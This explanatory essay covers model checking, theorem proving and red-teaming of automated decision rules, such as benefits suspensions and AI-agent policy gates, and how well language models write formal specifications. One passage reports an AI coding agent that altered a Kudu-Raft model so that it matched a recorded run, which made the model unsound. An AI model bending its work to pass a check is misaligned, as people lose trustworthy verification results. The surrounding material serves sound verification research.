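# Model checking automated decision rules, and combining it with proof and red-teaming before deployment

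## What automated decision rules are, and what the three methods can show

An automated decision rule is an instruction for a system to take a certain action whenever certain conditions hold, without a human deciding each case. Governments and companies use such rules to suspend welfare payments, grant access to buildings and files, control vehicles and limit what AI software may do. An error in a rule repeats in every case that meets the rule's conditions, so it is worth looking for errors before the rule goes live, and three methods can help find them. Model checking automatically searches through everything that a model of the rules can do. Theorem proving derives a requirement through logical steps that a computer checks. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for ways to make the system fail. Using all three in that order before deciding on release is somewhat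 like the staged approval of new drugs.

The rules are often short. A public benefits rule might suspend a job seeker's payment if he misses an appointment without a reasonable excuse. An access control rule might let an employee into the payments system if she works in the finance department. European Union law limits a lorry driver to nine hours at the wheel a day, or ten hours on at most two days a week, and a tachograph (a recording device in the cab) computes whether the driver has kept to the limit. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as sending messages or changing files. Its rules may be in a policy gate, which is ordinary code that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. For example, the gate might block any e-mail to an outside address if the agent has opened a customer's file.

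Many of these rules begin as law. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "computational law" for a law that software will enforce, such as one on building permits, traffic fines or eligibility for benefits. Its main case is the driving-time rule. Even a term that the regulation defines, such as "driving time", causes trouble once a device has to compute it, and courts in Spain, France and Germany have already ruled on disputes. The paper covers only decisions that leave an official no discretion, on the assumption that nobody would automate the other kind.

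Australia automated a discretionary decision by accident. Since 2018, its Targeted Compliance Framework has required job seekers to complete set activities in return for income support. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, people who persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse face penalties ranging from suspension to cancellation of their payments. A 2022 change in the law gave officials discretion over whether to cancel. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, nobody coded that step into the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically once a failure was on record. The error went unnoticed from April 2022 to September 2023, and the department then took almost ten months to pause the cancellations. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers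 benefits* gives the figure of 1,009 in its title but also mentions 964 people. The difference matches the 45 people the Commonwealth Ombudsman counts under a separate section of the act.

### Rules that look right singly

A lawyer comparing the amended act with the Australian rule could have seen the mistake. Other mistakes appear only when several rules act one after another. Suppose a company has two sensible access rules. An employee who changes department receives the new department's permissions, and she keeps any old permissions she needs for unfinished work until that work is done. A clerk enters an invoice and, before anyone has paid it, moves to the department that approves invoices. She can now approve her own invoice, which the company separated the departments to prevent.

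Katoen (2013), in *Introduction to Model Checking*, has a smaller example, with the advantage that one can follow every move. Three processes run side by side and share a number, x:

- Inc: if x is below 200, add 1.
- Dec: if x is above 0, subtract 1.
- Reset: if x equals 200, set x to 0.

The value of x can leave the range 0 to 200, even though each process tests x before changing it and no process running alone can push it out of range. This is possible because another process can change x between the test and the change. Suppose x is 200. Dec finds that x is above 0, but before it can subtract, Reset finds that x equals 200 and sets it to 0. Dec then subtracts 1, and x is −1. The same thing can happen in a benefits office when a nightly program reads that a payment is under suspension, a caseworker lifts the suspension, and the program then stops the payment anyway.

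Careful reading is an unreliable way to find this sort of error. According to Katoen, manual code inspection detects between 31 and 93 per cent of defects, with a median of about 60 per cent, and inspectors find timing errors between processes hard to catch.

### States, steps and traces

Before a machine can search for bad sequences, someone must state exactly what the system can do, which takes only a few terms.

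A state is the value of every variable in the model at one moment. For the driving-time rule, the state has to include the hours driven today and the number of ten-hour days already used this week, because whether a tenth hour is lawful depends on both. A step takes the system from one state to the next. A transition system consists of a set of states, the starting states, and the allowed steps between states. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, wrote it as a triple ⟨S, R, s₀⟩, where S is the set of states, possibly infinite, R is the relation between a state and its possible successors, and s₀ is the initial state. A trace is one possible sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, in which R holds between each state and the next. A state is reachable if some sequence of allowed steps leads to it from a starting state.

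R may allow a state to have several successors. The modeller uses this when nobody knows in advance what will happen next, such as whether Dec or Reset will move first, or whether a claimant will answer a letter before the deadline. R then includes both possibilities, so the system has many traces.

The modeller also chooses how finely to divide the steps, and the result can depend on that choice. Pnueli points out that one user may treat an instruction that replaces y by f(y) as a single indivisible step, while another, who worries about interference from other programs, may split it into two steps, copying y into t and then putting f(t) into y. In Katoen's example, two models of exactly the same rules give different results. If x starts at 0 and each test is combined with the change that follows it in one step, the model has 201 reachable states and no error. If the test and the change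 are separate steps, the model must also record whether each of the three processes is about to test or about to act. It then has at most 1,616 states (202 values of x, from −1 to 200, times eight combinations of positions), and one of the traces leads to −1.

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must and must not do, such as "x stays between 0 and 200". Pnueli argued that the prevalent notions of a correct program reduce to two, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that a property holds in every reachable state. Eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another is guaranteed to follow, as when an operating system receives a request and later grants it. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about change over time, expresses both with operators such as "always" and "eventually".

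### From hand proof to automatic search

Pnueli needed such a language because he was interested in programs that do not stop. Earlier work on program correctness, which Katoen traces to Turing in 1949 and Hoare in 1969, mostly dealt with programs that take an input, compute an output and halt. An operating system should keep running, and so should a benefits system. Pnueli still relied on proof, and proofs by hand were long. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Allen Emerson recalled "something like 15-page papers" that proved half a page of program correct. In the early 1980s Emerson and Edmund Clarke in the United States, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in France, proposed having a machine search the program's states instead. Clarke's *The Birth of Model Checking* quotes his and Emerson's 1981 claim that nobody needs to construct a proof for concurrent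 systems with finitely many states. In *Turing Lecture*, Emerson, Clarke and Sifakis recall that colleagues were confused by the idea and showed little interest, and that many thought it could not work well in practice. Hardware and software makers came to use it widely, and the three shared the 2007 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

### What each method delivers

A model checker takes a finite model and a property, and decides whether every trace of the model satisfies the property. If a trace does not, most model checkers return it as a counterexample. For the version of Katoen's example with separate tests, the counterexample is the sequence above, in which x climbs to 200, Dec tests, Reset tests and sets x to 0, and then Dec subtracts. An engineer can replay the sequence and see which rule to change. Emerson and colleagues think the importance of counterexamples is impossible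 to overestimate, and note that some people use model checking only to find them. Clarke's early checker, EMC, did not produce counterexamples, but Michael Browne added them to a successor in 1984.

The search checks unlikely traces as thoroughly as likely ones, which is its great advantage over relying on a tester to imagine them. Katoen's examples include the Needham-Schroeder protocol, a published scheme by which two computers establish each other's identity. Model checking exposed an error in it that had gone undiscovered for 17 years.

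A model checking result is about the model, and it applies to the real system only as far as the model is faithful. In his part of the Turing Lecture, Sifakis explains why faithful models are easier to build in some fields than in others. Engineers can generate exact finite models of hardware from the design files. For software, they must first settle what every construct of the programming language means, and then simplify. For hardware and software together, he wrote, nobody yet knew how to build faithful models at the same level of detail. Size also limits model checking, because n processes with m states each may have mⁿ states in combination. Much of the research on search algorithms has gone into coping with that growth.

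A model checker that has passed the counter with a limit of 200 has shown nothing about a limit of 201. Theorem proving can cover all limits at once. Let the limit N be any whole number above zero, and treat each test and the change that follows it as one step. At the start x is 0, which is in range. Inc adds 1 only when x is below N, so x is at most N afterwards. Dec subtracts 1 only when x is above 0, so x does not fall below 0. Reset makes x 0. Every step from a state in range therefore leads to another state in range, so x is in range in every reachable state, whatever N is. A statement that is true at the start and preserved by every step from any state in which it is true is called an inductive invariant. Pnueli already called induction the universally accepted way to establish invariance.

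The proof treats each test and the change that follows it as one step. If the deployed program lets another process run between them, x can still reach −1, even though the proof is valid. Proof also gives less help when something is wrong. A stalled attempt may mean that the property is false, or only that nobody has found the right argument, and the prover has to work out which. Emerson and colleagues list this limited help with finding bugs among the reasons proof-based methods spread more slowly.

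Red-teamers attack the running system, with its actual forms, data feeds and staff, and they need no model of it. Any failure they cause is therefore known to be possible in the real system. However, they can try only some of the system's possible behaviour. A red team that suspected a fault in the counter might trigger Dec and Reset together thousands of times and never hit the brief interval in which Reset has to act for the fault to appear. Katoen repeats the old rule that testing can show the presence of errors but not their absence, because the behaviour that nobody tried may contain the fatal one. The rule also applies to red-teaming, which is testing in which an adversary picks the tests, although a clever adversary improves the odds of finding a fault.

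| Method | Object examined | What a pass means | What a failure yields | What is left uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking | A finite model of the rules and their surroundings | Every trace of the model satisfies the property | A counterexample: a trace that breaks the property | Differences between model and real system; larger cases than the model contains; requirements that nobody wrote down |
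| Theorem proving | A mathematical description of the rules, often with no limit on the number of cases | The property holds in all cases that meet the stated assumptions | An unfinished proof, which may or may not point to a real error | Situations in which an assumption is false; differences between description and deployed code; requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Red-teaming | The real system, or a working copy of it | These attackers found no failure with the time and access they had | A real failure that others can reproduce and study | Everything the attackers did not try |

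The Australian error shows how much can go wrong when a requirement is missing from the specification. If an engineer had modelled the cancellation software and checked that no payment ends unless there is a failure on record, the model checker would have passed it, a proof would have succeeded, and both results would have been correct. If the property had been that no payment ends unless an official has decided to end it, the model checker would have returned a counterexample a few steps long. Katoen distinguishes verification, which checks that people are building the thing right, from validation, which checks that they are building the right thing. Someone had to add the amended act's new requirement to the specification. iTnews reports that this did not happen partly because people wrongly assumed that the officials who drafted the law also knew how the software worked. A red team that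 included a benefits lawyer would have had a fair chance of noticing the error. Outside lawyers noticed it seventeen months after it began, while advising the department on something else.

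## Describing the rules and their surroundings as a model

A model checker needs a transition system to check a requirement against. To build one from a set of decision rules, a modeller chooses the variables that make up a state and turns each rule into a condition and an update. She then adds what claimants, caseworkers and other systems may do, as steps that the rules do not control. Adding these steps takes some knowledge of how the office really works, and nothing in the text of the rules indicates that they are needed.

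### From written rules to steps

Which variables the model needs depends on the requirements. *Trust by design* (2026) models a refund procedure with four requirements. Only specialised staff may handle a claim, nobody may decide their own claim, the office may replace the person deciding at most once, and every case must come to a proper end. The model therefore has to record who made the claim, who is deciding it and whether a replacement has already happened. If the only requirement were that cases come to an end, the model could probably leave out the names.

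The same test, whether any requirement depends on a detail, applies to models of software. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses AI coding agents to write models of existing programs, including Papaya, a hash map (a table that stores entries under keys). The Papaya model kept a marker byte and a pointer for each slot because one requirement was that no entry gets lost. It left out the hash function, which computes where an entry goes, because no requirement depended on it.

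Once the variables are fixed, each rule becomes a condition for taking a step and an update that gives some variables new values and leaves the rest unchanged. *Chapter in Software Specification Methods* (2006) specifies a whole invoice system with one formula for the starting states and another for the allowed steps. Administrative rules often fit this form easily. In *Managing Administrative Law Cases using an Adaptable Model-driven Norm-enforcing Tool*, Steketee, Verheijen and van Binsbergen (2025) wrote out the procedure for relief from municipal taxes. An official may grant a request if the applicant's income does not exceed a limit (the condition), and the applicant then has relief (the update).

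The official in that system can also break the rules. If granting relief would be a violation, the button for it turns red, but he can still press it. Once he confirms, the act goes ahead and the tool records the violation. The tool relies on eFLINT, a language for legal norms. Van Binsbergen, Esterhuyse and Müller (2025) explain in *Reflections on the design, applications and implementations of the normative specification language* that eFLINT separates what a person is able to do from what the norms permit. A model that contains only permitted acts cannot show what happens after someone takes a forbidden one.

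The model includes every action people may take, but not how likely each one is. An environment assumption is anything assumed in the model about people, data, hardware or other systems, for example that the post never loses a letter. These assumptions are worth writing down because every result from the model depends on them.

### A benefit case with four variables

Suppose a benefits office needs documents from a claimant and suspends her account if they do not arrive. Four variables describe her case, each with two values. The account is active or suspended, the documents are missing or received, the office has sent a notice or it has not, and an appeal is pending or it is not. That makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The case starts with an active account, missing documents, no notice and no appeal. Six rules govern it:

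| Rule | Condition | Update | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents missing, no notice sent | Notice sent | Office |
| 2 | Account active, documents missing, notice sent | Account suspended | Office |
| 3 | Account active, documents missing | Documents received | Claimant, by uploading them if she chooses |
| 4 | Account suspended, documents received | Account active | Office |
| 5 | Account suspended, no appeal pending | Appeal pending | Claimant, if she chooses |
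| 6 | Appeal pending, documents received | Appeal decided and no longer pending, account active | Office |

One step happens at a time, and when two rules apply at once, either may go first. Nothing in the list looks alarming. The claimant gets a letter before she loses her money, and she can have it restored through reinstatement or appeal.

A case this small can be searched by hand. Start with the first state, apply every rule whose condition holds, write down any new state, and repeat until no new ones turn up. The search reaches six of the sixteen combinations:

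| State | Account | Documents | Notice | Appeal | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (start) | Active | Missing | Not sent | None | Rule 1 to B; rule 3 to C |
| B | Active | Missing | Sent | None | Rule 2 to D; rule 3 to E |
| C | Active | Received | Not sent | None | None |
| D | Suspended | Missing | Sent | None | Rule 5 to F |
| E | Active | Received | Sent | None | None |
| F | Suspended | Missing | Sent | Pending | None |

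In state D the claimant has lost her benefit because her documents are missing. She can no longer send them, because rule 3 allows uploads only while the account is active. She can appeal, which moves her to state F, but she stays there because rule 6 allows a decision only after the documents have arrived. No reachable state combines received documents with a suspended account or a pending appeal, so rules 4 and 6, which cover reinstatement and appeal decisions, can never run.

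Many tools look for this sort of trouble by searching for deadlocks. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026) defines a deadlock as a state from which no further transitions are possible. By that definition C, E and F are deadlocks, although in C and E the documents have arrived, the benefit continues and there is nothing left to do. The modeller therefore has to mark which states count as finished. *VeriNC* (2026), which concerns the design of computer networks, uses a search that reports a deadlock when a state has no successor, but handles states in which the system has terminated separately. D is not a deadlock, because the claimant can still lodge an appeal, even though the appeal is useless.

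The DEVS framework also checks that a system can reach every phase its designers specified. The equivalent check here is whether a case can ever reach a state in which it is suspended and its documents have been received. It cannot, and this points directly to the faulty rule.

The repair is to drop "account active" from the condition of rule 3, so that a claimant can upload documents whenever they are missing. D and F then have a way out, and three more states become reachable:

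| State | Account | Documents | Notice | Appeal | Possible steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G (from D) | Suspended | Received | Sent | None | Rule 4 to E; rule 5 to H |
| H (from F or G) | Suspended | Received | Sent | Pending | Rule 4 to I; rule 6 to E |
| I (from H) | Active | Received | Sent | Pending | Rule 6 to E |

In the model with nine reachable states, every suspended case can be reinstated. From D, the claimant uploads and the office reinstates her (D, G, E). From F, she uploads and the office decides her appeal (F, H, E). Reinstatement isn't guaranteed, though, because she may never upload anything. Stating a requirement such as "every suspended case *will* be reinstated" takes the temporal properties described in the next section.

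The longer table also raises questions that the office should answer. In state I, the office has reinstated the claimant but still has to decide her appeal, which may be harmless. State F is more worrying. A claimant may appeal because she thinks the office had no right to ask for the documents, yet under rule 6 the office will not decide her appeal until she hands them over. The repaired model satisfies "every suspended case can be reinstated" despite this problem.

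### Where models go wrong

In the nine-state model, received documents stay received, but medical certificates expire. The modeller therefore adds a step, outside the office's control, in which received documents may become missing again. This makes only one more state reachable (active, missing, notice sent, appeal pending), but it creates a new trace. The claimant gets a letter, uploads her certificate and keeps her benefit, as in A, B, E. A year later the certificate expires, which returns her to B, and rule 2 suspends her at once. She gets no second letter, because the notice variable is still set to "sent" from the first.

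The modeller could easily miss this even with the expiry step in place. Suppose the requirement is that no account is suspended unless the office has sent a notice. That holds in all ten reachable states, because the model records only whether the office has ever sent a letter. The requirement needs to be about a letter for the current request, but the modeller removed that detail when she gave the notice only two values. She also removed the difference between the office sending a letter and the claimant getting it. Steketee and colleagues allow a third value, "unknown", for yes-or-no facts in their tax cases, because information about an applicant often arrives in batches. The benefit model has no such value for documents that have arrived but that nobody has opened.

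A model must leave out some detail, or it becomes too large to search. Cheng and colleagues make this choice explicit by keeping a detailed reference model of a program and deriving smaller models from it for particular scenarios. One smaller model sets the limit on machine crashes to zero to focus the search on whether a computer reads out-of-date information. It also replaces the full exchange of votes and timeouts with a single step that picks a leader among several computers. In principle, any error in the smaller model is also an error in the reference model. But the smaller model can miss errors in the reference model, so finding no errors with crashes switched off is no evidence about crashes.

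A model can also allow too much. Cheng and colleagues found that AI agents often write models that omit important behaviour, which hides errors, and admit states the real system never reaches, which causes false alarms. In one case an agent had to repair a model of Kudu-Raft, software that keeps copies of a log on several machines, because the model could not reproduce a recorded run. The agent changed the model so that each new message overwrote the end of the log, whatever was there. The model then matched the recording, but it also allowed a late message to erase an entry that the machines had already agreed on. Checking the model against the requirement that the copies agree exposed the bad repair.

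This matters more as people hand the modelling to AI. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) tested how well language models turn English descriptions into specifications in TLA+, a widely used modelling language. Even when given the names of the required interfaces, the best model got 26 per cent right on a set of 100. Cheng and colleagues had far better results with agents that could read the program, compare the model with recorded runs and try again. They report 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, most of them found by model checking. A benefits office with only a written policy, and no running program to compare the model with, is closer to the situation tested in *TLA+-Bench*.

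Modellers also commonly leave out time. In the benefit model, rule 2 can follow rule 1 immediately. If the law gives the claimant 14 days to reply, the trace A, B, D stands both for a lawful suspension on the fifteenth day and for an unlawful one a second after the letter went out, and no check on this model can distinguish them. The modeller could add a counter of days since the notice, let "a day passes" be an outside step, and allow rule 2 only when the counter has reached 14. A model with time can answer questions such as whether a deadlock can occur within an hour of a system reset, which is an example from *VoxLogicA UI* (2025). The counter makes the model larger, and not every language supports clocks. Van Binsbergen and colleagues list them among the extensions to eFLINT that they have not yet considered.

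Even the unit of time can change the result. When Guintchev and colleagues put the European driving-time rule into a formal language, the rule took two lines but relied on definitions elsewhere, including the definition of a time. They used whole hours to keep the example simple and noted that minutes would make sense for the actual regulation. If a tachograph rounded down to whole hours, a day of nine hours and fifty minutes would count as nine, and a driver could work such days all week without breaking the formal rule.

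### Turning a written policy into rules for an AI agent

An AI agent that deals with customers usually has a written policy to follow, and a program can now turn it into rules for a policy gate. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often the resulting rules are defective. Their compiler, NOMOS, splits the policy into clauses and has a language model propose rules for each clause. It then checks the proposed rules with ordinary code and sends the gate those that pass. Each rule names the tools it guards (the functions the agent can call, such as one that cancels a booking) and a condition. A prohibition blocks the tools while its condition is true, and a precondition blocks them until its condition is true. If the gate lacks the relevant fact, a precondition therefore blocks the call, while a prohibition lets it through.

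The policies came from τ²-bench, a public test in which agents handle simulated customers of an airline and a shop. The language model proposed 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for the shop. None of them named a tool that did not exist, but many could not work as written:

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the very tool that would satisfy its condition | 0 | 4 |
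| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for tools that only look something up | 5 | 0 |
| The condition depends on information that the guarded tool does not take | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool, and the compiler cannot narrow it down | 11 | 2 |
| Candidates repaired or rejected | 29 of 79 (37%) | 7 of 53 (13%) |

These percentages need some care because the candidates came from five runs over the same policy, so one misreading can count several times. Only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained after the compiler merged duplicates. A separate experiment tested the checks more directly. Yu and colleagues took a fresh set of candidates and switched every check off, and 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. With the checks on, neither set contained any such rules.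 The language model was fairly small, with 26 billion parameters, but a frontier model made two of the same kinds of mistake. One of its rules required authentication before any of the airline's 14 tools could be used, although the airline had no tool for authenticating anyone. All three researchers work for Corners, the company that built NOMOS. Corners has not released the compiler, so outsiders can inspect the rules but cannot reproduce them.

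The worst retail defect came from a sensible clause: "At the beginning of the conversation, you have to authenticate the user identity". The language model turned it into a rule that blocked all tools until the customer was authenticated, including the two used to authenticate customers by looking them up by e-mail address or by name and postcode. No conversation could have got past its first step. NOMOS repaired the rule by removing those two tools from the list of blocked tools.

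This defect can be found without a model checker. The checks in NOMOS are static, meaning they inspect the rules without running them or stepping through any states. They compare each candidate with the list of tools and with two tables prepared by a person. One table shows which tools can satisfy each condition, and the other shows what information each condition reads. The checks take milliseconds, which makes them a good tradeoff for rules of such a narrow form.

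Checking one rule at a time would not have helped the benefit claimant, though. Upload needs an active account, and reinstatement needs received documents. Neither rule blocks the step that would satisfy its own condition, so each passes the check, and the problem appears only when the two are combined. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They wrote a file of two rules, each of which blocks the tool that the other needs, and NOMOS loaded it without reporting an error. A search through the reachable states would have found the circular dependency.

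Static checks also cannot show whether a workable rule matches the policy's meaning. In a trial with a telephone company's policy, one clause required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time agents should send them. The rule passed every static check. The team caught the error by replaying recorded conversations, where the rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

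An airline rule had a subtler fault. The policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them upgrade the cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule refused both. The researchers had made the same mistake in their own hand-written reference rules, so comparing the two sets could not reveal it. They noticed it only when they had another language model judge individual refusals against the full policy.

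Clauses that never become rules are even harder to notice. The compiler produced candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. With the gate in place, the share of the agent's changes to bookings, orders and accounts that broke the policy, as measured by the handwritten rules, fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop. Of the shop's 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, one on where refunds may go and the other on exchanging an item for itself.

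## Writing the properties that must hold over time

In the repaired benefit model, a suspended claimant can get her account back, but nothing guarantees that she will. The property given to the model checker has to specify whether the office requires recovery to be possible or guaranteed. Temporal logic can express either requirement.

### Operators and paths

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one trace at a time. A plain statement such as "account suspended" is about the first state of the trace only. Four operators extend it to later states:

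| Operator | Usual letter | Meaning at a given moment |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G | p holds now and in every later state |
| eventually p | F | p holds now or in some later state |
| next p | X | p holds in the next state |
| p until q | U | q holds now or later, and p holds in every state before that |

The formulas below use words because the benefit case already uses letters for its states. An arrow means "if … then". A system satisfies an LTL formula if all its traces do.

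LTL describes infinite traces, so a benefit case that ends must be extended. The usual way is to give every state an extra step that changes nothing, so that a finished case stays finished. The same step can represent delay, as when a claimant never uploads her documents or a caseworker never opens the file. The rest of this section uses the benefit model with these extra steps, so anyone in it may delay for ever.

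Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the futures that can branch off from a state. It puts "on all paths" or "on some path" before each temporal operator, where a path is a trace that starts from the current state. For example, "on all paths eventually active" means that the account will become active whatever anyone does, while "on some path eventually active" means only that it could become active.

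### Safety, liveness and two templates

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A trace violates it at a definite moment, and nothing later can repair the violation. For example, if the office suspends an account without notice, the trace up to that point is enough to prove the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Only an infinite trace can violate it, because after any finite part of a trace the good thing may still happen.

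"The office eventually decides every appeal" is a weak liveness property, because a decision after forty years would satisfy it. "The office decides every appeal within 14 days" is a safety property, because an appeal still undecided on the fifteenth day violates it, whatever happens later. LTL formulas can't refer to clock time, so *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) left requirements such as a response within five seconds out of its test set. A modeller can still express a deadline by adding a counter of days to the state, as the previous section did for the reply period, and setting a limit on the counter.

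Many administrative requirements fit one of two templates. The first is "A must precede B", written as (not B) weak-until A. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for an AI agent that books business trips and must check the distance before booking a train or flight. Unlike the ordinary "until", "weak until" doesn't require A to happen if B never does. With the ordinary "until", an agent that neither checked a distance nor booked anything would break the rule.

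The problem with this template is that one A permits every later B. Anand and colleagues therefore tie each check to a route, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking to Montreal. The benefit case had the same problem when certificates could expire, because the first letter permitted every later suspension. A better requirement is: always (documents expire → (the office does not suspend weak-until the office sends a letter)). The trace in which a claimant loses her benefit without a second letter violates this formula.

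The second template is "every A is followed by B", written as always (A → eventually B). A single B can follow several As, so one reply to a claimant who has sent three complaints satisfies the formula. Precedence rules usually need to be paired with a rule of this kind. In the travel example, an agent that checks the distance and then stops has broken no precedence rule, so Anand and colleagues also require that a successful booking eventually happens. Because an agent's session ends at some point, they take "eventually" to mean before the end of the session, which means a finite trace can violate the requirement.

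### Three properties of the benefit case

The office might want the following three properties, where "decided" means that an appeal is no longer pending:

| Property | First version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| (a) always (suspended → notice sent) | Holds | Holds |
| (b) always (appeal pending → eventually appeal decided) | Fails under any fairness assumption | Holds only if the claimant eventually uploads and the office eventually acts |
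| (c) on all paths always (suspended → on some path eventually active) | Fails | Holds without any fairness assumption |

Property (a) is a safety property, and readers can confirm it from the list of states. The office has sent a notice in every suspended state (D and F in the first version; D, F, G and H in the repaired one).

Property (b) is a liveness property. In the first version it fails on the trace A, B, D, F, F, F and so on, in which the claimant appeals and the case never moves again. A model in which people delay for ever can seem too pessimistic, so modellers may add a fairness assumption, which rules out traces in which a step stays possible for ever and nobody takes it. The assumption doesn't rule out this trace, because nothing except delay is possible in state F.

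After the repair, the claimant can upload her documents in state F, and two fairness assumptions are enough to make (b) hold. The first is that a claimant who remains able to upload eventually does, which moves the case to H. The second is that an office that remains able to decide an appeal eventually does, which moves the case to E. The second assumption has to be specifically about appeals, because an office that always reinstated people promptly but never opened an appeal could leave the case in state I forever.

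The office can make the second assumption true by hiring enough staff, but it cannot control the claimant, who may be ill or may dispute the request. Without the assumption about her, (b) fails in state F again. The property therefore holds only if the person the appeal is supposed to protect acts as assumed, and an office that reads only "property (b) holds" would not know this.

Property (c) needs no fairness assumption because it requires only that one path exist. The search in the previous section found such a path from every suspended state in the repaired version and from none in the first version.

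LTL cannot express property (c). The repair only removed a condition from a rule, so every trace of the first version of the model is also a trace of the repaired version. Any LTL formula that holds for all traces of the repaired version therefore holds for all traces of the first. Property (c) holds in the repaired version but fails in the first, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. An office that wants to check whether claimants are ever trapped needs CTL or a similar logic.

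### Passing for a bad reason

An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose the office requires that every suspended claimant whose documents have arrived is eventually reinstated: always ((suspended and documents received) → eventually active). The first version of the model passes because no suspended claimant can submit documents. The repaired version fails unless we assume that the office eventually acts, so anyone choosing between the two on this result alone would keep the version that leaves claimants stuck in suspension.

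A pass of this kind is called vacuous. The simplest test is to check whether the trigger can happen at all: on some path eventually (suspended and documents received). In the first version it cannot. Another test is to replace the part after the arrow with something impossible and run the check again. If the property still passes, that part had no effect on the result. The modeller can also introduce an error into the rules on purpose. If "notice sent" is deleted from the condition of rule 2, the office can suspend an account straight from state A, and property (a) should fail. It does, which is some evidence that its earlier pass was not vacuous.

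Assumptions can also make a pass vacuous. The fairness assumption about the claimant was that she eventually uploads her documents if she remains able to. Suppose a modeller shortens this to "the claimant eventually uploads her documents". In the first version nobody can upload after a suspension, so the shorter assumption rules out every trace that contains a suspension, and therefore every appeal. Property (b) then passes even though no appeal can be decided in the model. The test for triggers catches this if the modeller runs it with the assumption switched on.

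A formula can also be trivially true in the cases that matter. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) gives the example of a system that allows manual override except under two special conditions. The language model GPT 5-mini wrote, in effect, "always, if automatic control is selected and neither condition is present, the next state permits override". When either condition is present, the "if" part is false, so the formula is true whether or not the system permits override. The formula therefore omits the prohibition. A reachability test would not expose the mistake, because the "if" part is true in other cases.

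### How people misread the formulas

Experts make mistakes with LTL too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) describes a talk on robot planning that two of the team attended. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained an error, and neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew LTL, noticed it. Over two years, Greenman and colleagues then surveyed 158 students in three rounds and 29 researchers in a fourth, 22 of whom worked at least partly on formal methods or verification.

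The surveys asked people to translate LTL formulas into English, translate English into LTL, and judge whether a given trace satisfied a given formula. Both students and researchers made errors, most often when translating English into LTL, which is what someone writing a specification has to do. Each researcher answered only two questions of that kind, so the survey is better evidence that experts make these errors than of how often they make them.

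Some of the questions show how easily this happens. One was to translate "If x1 is ever true at some point, x2 must always be true" into a formula. If x1 is "the claimant appeals" and x2 is "her file is locked", the office probably means that the file stays locked from the appeal onwards, which is always (x1 → always x2). The tempting translation, (eventually x1) → (always x2), requires the file of anyone who will ever appeal to be locked from the first day. Another question was whether a trace of a panel of coloured lights satisfied the formula "Red". The red light was off in the first state and on in all the others. The trace does not satisfy the formula, because a formula without an operator is about the first state only.

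### How well language models translate

Language models can now produce such formulas from plain English, but on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations were correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies that cites this benchmark, calls specification the bottleneck in making AI agents safe. It also rates the certainty of seven of its nine main claims as very low.

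Both figures come from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that gives a model the description of a toy planning problem, such as restacking blocks, and asks for the starting state and the goal in PDDL, a standard language for planning problems. GPT-4o, with no worked examples, got 24.8 per cent right. The best result, 34.2 per cent, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after further training on the task. A planner could solve 94.4 per cent of the problems GPT-4o wrote, so most of the wrong ones ran without an error.

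These numbers may not be current, since both models date from 2024. Many of the errors came from ignoring the planning domain the models had been given, for example by adding object types it did not use, rather than from misunderstanding the English. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, that half of the benchmark's problems about painting floor tiles, 3,086 in all, contradict their reference answers. If the 2024 tests included the same faulty problems, excluding them would raise the two scores to at most about 31 and 42 per cent.

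A newer test gave scores in a similar range. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports 26.7 per cent on Planetarium problems, or 41.7 per cent when the prompt included a few worked examples. Of the 300 problems in the sample that Vaccarino and colleagues used, 58 were faulty, so even a perfect translator could have scored at most 80.7 per cent.

But a planning problem has only a start and a goal, so Planetarium does not test requirements about order. Results on LTL are mixed. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements from real software documents, five times each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. First-try accuracy ranged from 63 per cent for GPT 5-mini to 83 per cent for GPT 5.2. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports much lower accuracy on its own test set, with about 15 per cent for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27.8 per cent for the specialised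 system it introduces. Newcomb and Ochoa used newer models and accepted any formula that a person judged faithful to the requirement, which probably explains part of the gap.

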